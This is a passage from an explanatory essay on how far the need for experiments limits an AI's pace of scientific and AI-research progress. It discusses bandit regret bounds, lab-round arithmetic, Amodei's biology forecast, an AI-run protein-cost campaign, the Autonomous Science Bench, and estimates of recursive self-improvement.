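Society may also forbid some trials. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect limits on experiments with people, such as drug tests and trials of economic policies, however useful the results would be to an AI. Such limits hold back a more capable agent as much as any other, unless it can learn the same thing in a way that people accept.

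### Which bound applies

An agent can't lower the regret bound for a given class of environments by reasoning, but it can use reasoning to learn that its environment belongs to an easier class. Similarly, Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about self-destructive exploration doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out far-fetched environments.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 candidate drugs, a million patients and no idea which drug is best. The worst-case bound from earlier, $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$, gives a regret of about 1,580 cures. Now suppose a better chemist works out from published data that 990 of the drugs can't work. With ten candidates left, the bound is about 158. Each bound applies to every algorithm that starts with that many unrelated candidates. The chemist avoided most of the trials by reasoning from existing data, without violating either bound.

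*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that reasoning has limits too, because data can contain an answer that would take too long to compute. In its example, a map contains the shortest route through a list of cities, but checking every route between a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe. Better methods can avoid checking every route, and mathematicians have used them to find a route through 85,900 points and prove it is the shortest.

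According to the same essay, intelligence consists largely of stored patterns from earlier learning, so a mind that starts with no knowledge would need a great deal of data. This is an objection to Yudkowsky's webcam example if the superintelligence knows only what the webcam shows it. The objection has little force for an agent that has read most of what people have written, since other people have already run the experiments behind that knowledge.

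An agent can also decide not to explore. Like the seller who never tries the higher price again after six refusals, it then loses reward only if the option it neglects is better. Some loss is therefore unavoidable only if we count missed opportunities as well as the losses from trials. An agent that misses opportunities earns less than it could, but it doesn't have to wait for results.

### Trials, rounds and days

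Three factors determine how much an agent learns from experiments in a given time. *Throughput* is the number of experiments it runs, *modelling efficiency* is how much it can conclude from each result, and *exploration quality* is how informative its chosen experiments are. People who stress the need for experiments point out that thinking mostly improves the last two, and that neither helps if the agent runs no experiments. They add that judging which experiments are worth running takes experience in the field. An AI starts with little of its own, though its copies could pool what they learn.

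The factors affect a project's length differently. Suppose cells take 30 days to respond to a treatment, and a laboratory runs six rounds of 100 tests, using each round's results to plan the next.

| Change | Tests | Rounds | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 6 | 180 |
| Better analysis, so that 50 tests per round are enough | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Better choice of tests, so that three rounds are enough | 300 | 3 | 90 |
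| A substitute test that takes 10 days | 600 | 6 | 60 |
| Three rounds of the substitute test | 300 | 3 | 30 |

Better analysis halves the number of tests but saves no time. Better design halves the number of rounds, which saves 90 days. Each test still takes 30 days, so even an agent that needed only one round would have to wait 30 days.

Shortening the test itself requires a different discovery, such as a chemical marker that appears after ten days and predicts the 30-day result. Someone has to check the marker against 30-day results before relying on it. If no existing records include both measurements, the laboratory must run at least one more long test.

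How far the number of rounds can fall depends on the problem. In a bandit problem, running trials in a few batches of increasing size works almost as well as choosing each trial separately. With a long clicking lock, the agent has to finish one search before it can begin the next.

Amodei thinks biology is mostly of the first kind. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Many of them, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so an AI could work on them in parallel. He expects powerful AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often and to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat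 them an "irreducible" number of times.

This forecast of a century of progress in ten years implies that the longest chain of biology experiments that must run one after another can't take more than ten years. Amodei considers this realistic because a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year and might need only a few attempts. Drugs against ageing are harder because the outcome takes decades to appear. He hopes to find reliable early markers for those, which would be substitute tests like the one in the table.

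His main evidence that intelligence is scarce is that the same few researchers often make several of the major discoveries, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Smarter researchers might have saved some of that time, but not all of it was wasted. Until 2007, no experiment had shown that the system protects bacteria from viruses.

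Amodei's critics think he sets the limit too low. They ask how anyone can be confident that a far greater intelligence would find no way around the delays he lists. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects AI to get around more of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. They still disagree about how soon this would happen and how much delay would be left.

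*Limits to Learning* asks whether you would rather have all the research papers of the next 50 years now or an IQ of 200, or even 400. Most people would probably choose the papers, but this is weak evidence that data are worth more than intelligence, because the papers contain 50 years of other people's thinking as well as their data. A fair comparison would offer only the raw measurements.

### Laboratories run by AI

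In the largest of the recent AI-run campaigns discussed here, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply without living cells, by mixing the cell's machinery with other ingredients in a test tube. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it took three rounds to beat the lowest previous cost, and the final cost was 40% below that earlier figure. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports that the yield per litre rose by 27%.

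R&D World reports that the work took six months and cut the cost of a standard test protein to $422 per gram, from an implied starting cost of about $700. The campaign therefore averaged about 6,000 mixtures and one month per round. Even at one a day, testing the mixtures in sequence would have taken almost a century. Parallel testing removed nearly all of that time, and the remaining months depended on the number and length of the rounds.

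The campaign doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choice of mixtures. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, which summarises an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, credits round-the-clock experiments and shared data across a hundred parallel hypotheses rather than superior intelligence. It also claims that such models can already design experiments better than people. Both the investor and the executive have a stake in automated laboratories. Separating the two explanations would require giving human scientists the same robots, number of mixtures and six rounds.

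*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) fixes the number of experiments. An AI agent receives a list of candidate designs and a few results, then orders tests in a set number of equal batches. In five of the six campaigns, the laboratory is a program that returns measurements from published experiments, and the sixth uses a simulation. To pass, the agent must find enough good designs and produce a formula that ranks designs it could not test.

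The table shows how many good designs an agent needs to find in five of the campaigns, and how many it would find on average if it chose tests at random.

| Campaign | Candidates | Rounds × tests per round | Good designs found at random | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-cutting enzymes | 20,000 | 4 × 96 | 76 | 190 |
| Biosensors | 677 | 3 × 10 | 2.6 | 21 |
| Catalysts for making propylene | 736 | 3 × 20 | 1.1 | 7 |
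| Conditions for a chemical reaction | 2,764 | 4 × 48 | 12 | 32 |
| Catalysts for making oxygen | 3,419 | 4 × 48 | 16 | 55 |

An agent that passes therefore gets between 2.5 and eight times as many good designs from the same number of tests. The best of the ten combinations of agent and model passed 13 of its 18 trials (72%). On the hardest campaign, all ten together passed five of 30 trials. Exploring well can thus make a large difference, but these agents don't yet do it reliably. Wen and Liu only estimated how long human experts would need, so the results don't compare the agents with people. The results also can't show whether a better agent would need fewer rounds, because every agent gets the same number.

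None of the formulas that Wen and Liu built without ordering any tests passed the ranking requirement. Wen and Liu selected and adjusted the campaigns to ensure this, so the result doesn't prove that experiments are always necessary. Before the adjustments, some shortcuts worked well. In a sixth campaign, on magnetic alloys, picking the alloys closest to a composition known from the literature finds 39 of the 60 best. For the biosensors, a rule based only on the catalogue of variants still finds about 23 good designs in 30 tests, though it fails the ranking requirement. Prior knowledge can therefore replace much of the exploration in real scientific problems, and the benchmark measures performance on problems where it can't replace all of it.

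### Experiments in AI research

An AI that improves AI systems also has to run experiments, mostly training runs that test new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models, while the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

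Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: five for planning, programming and analysis, and five for training runs. An AI that does everything except the training runs ten times as fast cuts the project to 5.5 weeks, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even if the AI did that work instantly, the project would still take five weeks, unless the AI also chose better experiments or got more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. From past data, they estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points. For one point of capability to lead to at least one further point, it must therefore raise research effort by

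$$\frac{1}{6.5}\approx 15\%$$

Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit may have been close to zero, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.56 of another, and the acceleration dies out. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

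The calculation doesn't show whether experiments keep the figure below 15%. That depends on how easily researchers, human or AI, can substitute for experimental computing. If they can't, each further point of capability will add less than the last. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to measure how easily they can substitute, using changes in relative prices, was inconclusive.

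The same paper also cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Better decisions could mean fewer wasted training runs, though Anthropic was assessing its own product. But one estimate puts algorithmic progress at 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5 times for small ones. If some improvements appear only at large scale, small experiments will miss them.

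Buying more chips can often shorten a training run, but it doesn't speed up cells in a dish. More capable models can also earn money for those chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the strength of such feedback from the time an improvement takes to make research better. Suppose each improvement makes research 1.5 times as productive. After two years, productivity is 2.25 times as high if the delay is a year, and about five times as high if it is six months.

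Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure the role of experiments directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling researchers alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, experiments are already the main limit.
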